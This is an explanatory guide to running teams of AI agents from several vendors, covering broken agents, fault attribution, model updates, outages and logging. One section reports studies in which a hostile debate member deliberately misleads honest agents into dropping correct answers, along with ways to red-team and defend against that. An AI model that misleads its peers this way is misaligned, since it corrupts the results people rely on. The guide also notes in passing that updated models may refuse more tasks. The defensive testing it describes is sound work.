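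A broken agent may also advertise skills that it lacks. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MonoScale*, studied teams in which a router, a model that divides up a task and assigns the parts, could call on up to ten agents. In one version, four of the ten were broken:

- A search agent's tools always returned errors.
- A coding agent had an exaggerated description but could not run code.
- A document agent could write files and read spreadsheets but could not open other documents.
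- A multimedia agent claimed to handle video but had only audio tools.

With three working agents, a router running on Gemini 3 Pro did far better than one running on a small Qwen model. As the pool grew to include broken agents, the Gemini router's score on GAIA, a set of 165 practical questions, fell sharply. The Qwen router's score rose slightly because the researchers had given it written rules about when to use each agent. To produce these rules, their system wrote about 50 tasks suited to each new agent's description, attempted each task four times, and drew the rules from the successes and failures. This took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $19.50 per agent.

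The comparison is uneven because the Gemini router had no warm-up. In a more informative test with ten working agents, the Qwen router scored 55.2% with the warm-up and 42.4% without it. When the researchers removed only the rules drawn from failures, it scored 40.0%, so most of the benefit came from knowing when not to use an agent.

The rules also carried over to another vendor's model. A router on Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.8% with the rules from the Qwen router and 62.4% with its own, so an operator who changes the router may not have to create new rules from scratch.

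When a team's results get worse, the agent whose work changed most is not always the cause, because it may have received bad work from someone else. Yu and colleagues subtract the inherited part of each agent's decline:

unexplained decline = own decline − Σ (*w* × decline of an earlier agent)

The weight *w*, estimated from other runs, is how much of an earlier agent's decline carries over to a later agent. Suppose a planner's quality score falls by 0.4 and the coder's by 0.5, with a weight of 0.9. The planner's decline explains 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the coder's, which leaves 0.14 unexplained. This is less than the planner's own decline of 0.4, so the planner is the more likely source, even though the coder's score fell more.

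In tests with one disabled agent, this method correctly identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only each agent's own change. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent it selected raised the team's accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of a team with no disabled agent.

The method needs records of a healthy team for comparison. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) found that language models were poor at diagnosing faults from logs, although a matching healthy run helped with some kinds of fault. An operator should therefore save healthy runs of a fixed set of tasks. Once the faulty agent is known, the remedy is to stop sending it work, restore its last good version and redo the jobs that relied on it. In Shao and colleagues' tests, a written rule was enough to keep a router from calling a banned agent, but removing the agent from the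 router's list is safer.

### A deliberately misleading member

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested debates in which one member tried to persuade the others of a wrong answer. Each debate had three agents and four rounds of revision. The researchers compared three panels:

1. Three honest agents ran on the same model.
2. One of the three became hostile. Because it still ran on the same model as the others, neither greater ability nor a different vendor could explain the damage.
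3. The hostile agent stayed, but an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced one of the two remaining honest agents.

The table covers questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at first. It gives the percentage on which at least one of them was wrong by the end.

| Original model and questions | All honest | One hostile | One hostile, one honest replacement |
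|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

The hostile agent more than doubled Llama's losses, and the honest replacement brought them below those of the all-honest panel. For GPT-4.1, the hostile agent did clear damage only on the science questions, and the replacement undid about two-thirds of that damage.

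These figures suggest that one capable, honest member from another model family can help a team that already contains a hostile one. They don't establish that a different vendor protects a team. The replacement's own answers count towards the score in the last column, and gpt-oss-120b may be a stronger model that is harder to mislead. OpenAI also made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so only the Llama row combines models from different vendors.

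Overall accuracy can hide an attack. On the mathematics questions, the all-honest GPT-4.1 panel and the panel with a hostile copy each got 1,173 answers right. But 78 answers were correct only without the hostile agent, and another 78 only with it. The operator should check the saved first answers for correct ones that disappear after a particular member speaks. Another sign of an attack is a member that keeps its answer after a calculation or document has disproved it.

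An operator can test for this weakness by telling one member of a practice team to defend wrong answers on tasks with known solutions, then counting how many correct answers the others give up. Pappu and colleagues found that agents' tendency to compromise dilutes an expert's answer but also limits a hostile member's influence. A team shouldn't rely on this, and a better defense is to make agents check claims against evidence and to keep any member from approving its own work. If an agent appears hostile, the operator should cut off its access to tools and shared files, restore the answers the team had before that agent's messages, and find out how the attacker got in.

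Nilayam and colleagues tested one simple attack on questions with definite answers. They didn't study several hostile members working together or attacks on agents that can use tools. An attacker who controls the shared harness could reach every member, whatever its vendor.

### What adding or replacing a member costs

Adding a member increases the amount of reading as well as the number of answers. In a debate where every agent reads every other agent's messages, three agents read a total of six messages per round, and four agents read twelve. Replacing a member avoids this extra reading, but the team loses whatever the old member contributed.

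Nilayam and colleagues always kept three agents, so their results measure the effect of replacing an agent. In a second set of panels, they replaced one of three copies of a model with an outside agent that was either honest or hostile. The outside agent ran on gpt-oss-120b for the two larger models in the table and on Google's Gemma 2B for the small Llama model. The first three columns of figures give the original model's final accuracy.

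| Original model | Three copies | Honest outsider | Hostile outsider | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 34% |

The break-even risk is the chance of hostility at which the expected gain from an outsider falls to zero:

gain if honest / (gain if honest + loss if hostile)

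For Llama-3.1-70B, the gain from an honest outsider is 29.3 points and the loss from a hostile one is 20.0, so the result is 29.3/49.3, or 59%. If an honest outsider already on the team turns hostile, the team loses the sum of the two, 49.3 points.

Nilayam and colleagues report a much higher break-even risk for this panel, 98%, because they use a different measure, the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. That share was 89% with three copies and 90% with a hostile outsider. But with the outsider, the agents changed their answers in 44% of cases instead of 12%. The study's measure therefore doesn't reflect the rise in changes that ended in a wrong answer, from 11% to 40% of all cases.

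Even the lower figures are not a safe limit for admitting unknown agents. They are based on the assumption that losing a correct answer is no worse than missing an improvement, and on debates in which a hostile member could only argue. A hostile agent with access to files or payments could do much more harm.

### A vendor updates its model

Many vendors offer pinned versions, whose names should always refer to the same model. Other names refer to whichever version is newest. After an update, an agent may write longer messages, refuse more tasks, call tools differently or follow different conventions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Cat & Dog game. The agent's partners can then fail even though they haven't changed.

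Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to notice unannounced changes. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances that a model assigns to each possible next token:

1. Every hour, the program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. It averages each token's log probability over 24 requests and compares the result with the average over the next 24.
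3. It flags a change if the difference is large, both in absolute terms and compared with that service's usual variation.

The difference is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents.

One study monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where software reaches a particular model, at ten providers for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can host, so two companies that sell the "same" open model may run it differently. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes, though one host, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

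The method works only where a vendor provides log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of endpoints did. The method also doesn't identify the cause of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possible causes, including further training, compression of the model and new standing instructions. Some of these may not affect the operator's work.

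The operator should therefore rerun the pairing tests after any flagged or announced change. A team of three models has six ordered pairs, and an update to one model affects four of them. Suppose a planner and coder passed 180 of 200 test jobs before an update and 170 afterwards, with 16 new failures and 6 new successes. If the update had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The operator should run more jobs before deciding, and should know how many results normally change between two runs of the same version. If the drop is real, the operator can return to the old version, adjust the prompts or use another model for that role.

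### A vendor's service goes down

How much an outage matters depends on whether the team needs every vendor or can manage with any one of them. Suppose each of three vendors is up 99.5% of the time, which means about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If outages are independent and the team needs all three, it is up

0.995³ ≈ 98.5%

of the time and down for almost 11 hours a month. If any one vendor can take over all the work, the team stops only when all three are down at once:

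1 − 0.005³ ≈ 99.99999%

That is about four seconds of downtime a year.

But outages at different vendors can share a cause, because vendors may rent computers from the same cloud company or depend on the same network services. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time. An operator can create a similar weakness by buying several vendors' models through one cloud account.

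Suppose each of the three vendors is still up 99.5% of the time, but half of each vendor's downtime now comes from a host they all share.

| | Team needs all three | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outages | 98.5% | 99.99999% |
| Half the downtime from a shared host | 99.0% | 99.75% |

The backup arrangement is now down for about 22 hours a year instead of four seconds. The team that needs all three is down slightly less than before, because some of the outages overlap. These figures also assume that switching is instant and that the substitute can do the job.

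The usual signs of an outage are errors and timeouts, but a service can also slow down or reject some requests while accepting others. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 severe incidents in services that run language models and grouped the causes into infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. It recommends more automatic failover, which switches to a backup without waiting for a person.

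Operators need to practise failover. In chaos engineering, a method from Netflix, engineers cause failures on purpose to check that a system survives them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies this method to agents. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disrupt messages between agents and calls to models and tools. It records normal and disrupted runs in the same format, but the operator still has to compare them.

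An outage rehearsal should block one vendor in the middle of a job, not just between jobs. The substitute model then has to continue from another model's history, and the harness has to determine whether the interrupted request had already run. The operator should decide in advance what the team may do with a member missing. For example, if a three-agent vote loses one agent, the remaining two can't outvote a mistake by one of them, so important decisions may have to wait.

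### An operating routine

A few habits cover most of these failures:

1. Pin every model's version where the vendor allows it, and note when the vendor plans to retire it. If a partner's agent belongs to another company, ask for notice of changes and run a short check before important jobs.
2. Keep a fixed set of test jobs for each pair of models. Rerun it after any change of model, settings, prompt or harness, and on a regular schedule in case a vendor changes something without notice.
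3. Test a substitute for each role before it is needed, preferably one that doesn't share a host with the first choice. Repeat the rehearsal after either model changes, and confirm that the substitute's usage limits can handle the full workload.
4. Put new agents through a warm-up with limited permissions, including tasks they ought to refuse or pass on.
5. Log enough detail to trace a wrong result back through several agents.

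Since an error can surface several steps after it began, a log of final answers is not enough.

| What to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Vendor, model version and settings for each call | Did a model change before the results did? |
| Versions of the prompts and harness | Did the operator's own change cause the problem? |
| Each message as sent and as received | Did the error start with an agent or on the way? |
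| Tool calls and their results | Did the model misread good data or receive bad data? |
| First answers and later revisions | Whose message led an agent to drop a correct answer? |
| Timeouts, retries and substitutions | Which model actually did the work? |

These records also help assign responsibility. A vendor can investigate its own model or service, but it can't explain why the operator's harness dropped a field. When separate companies run the agents, each may have only part of the record. They should agree beforehand on a shared task number, how long each keeps its logs, who can stop a job and who checks the final result.

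The operator also has to check every vendor's terms. A customer's document may reach every vendor whose model reads the conversation, and these vendors may have different rules about how long they store data, where they process it and whether they train on it. A backup vendor needs the same approval as the main one before any outage, because an automatic switch could otherwise send confidential data to a company the customer never accepted. Some vendors forbid using their models' output to train competing models, which matters if the operator plans to train its own model on the team's logs.
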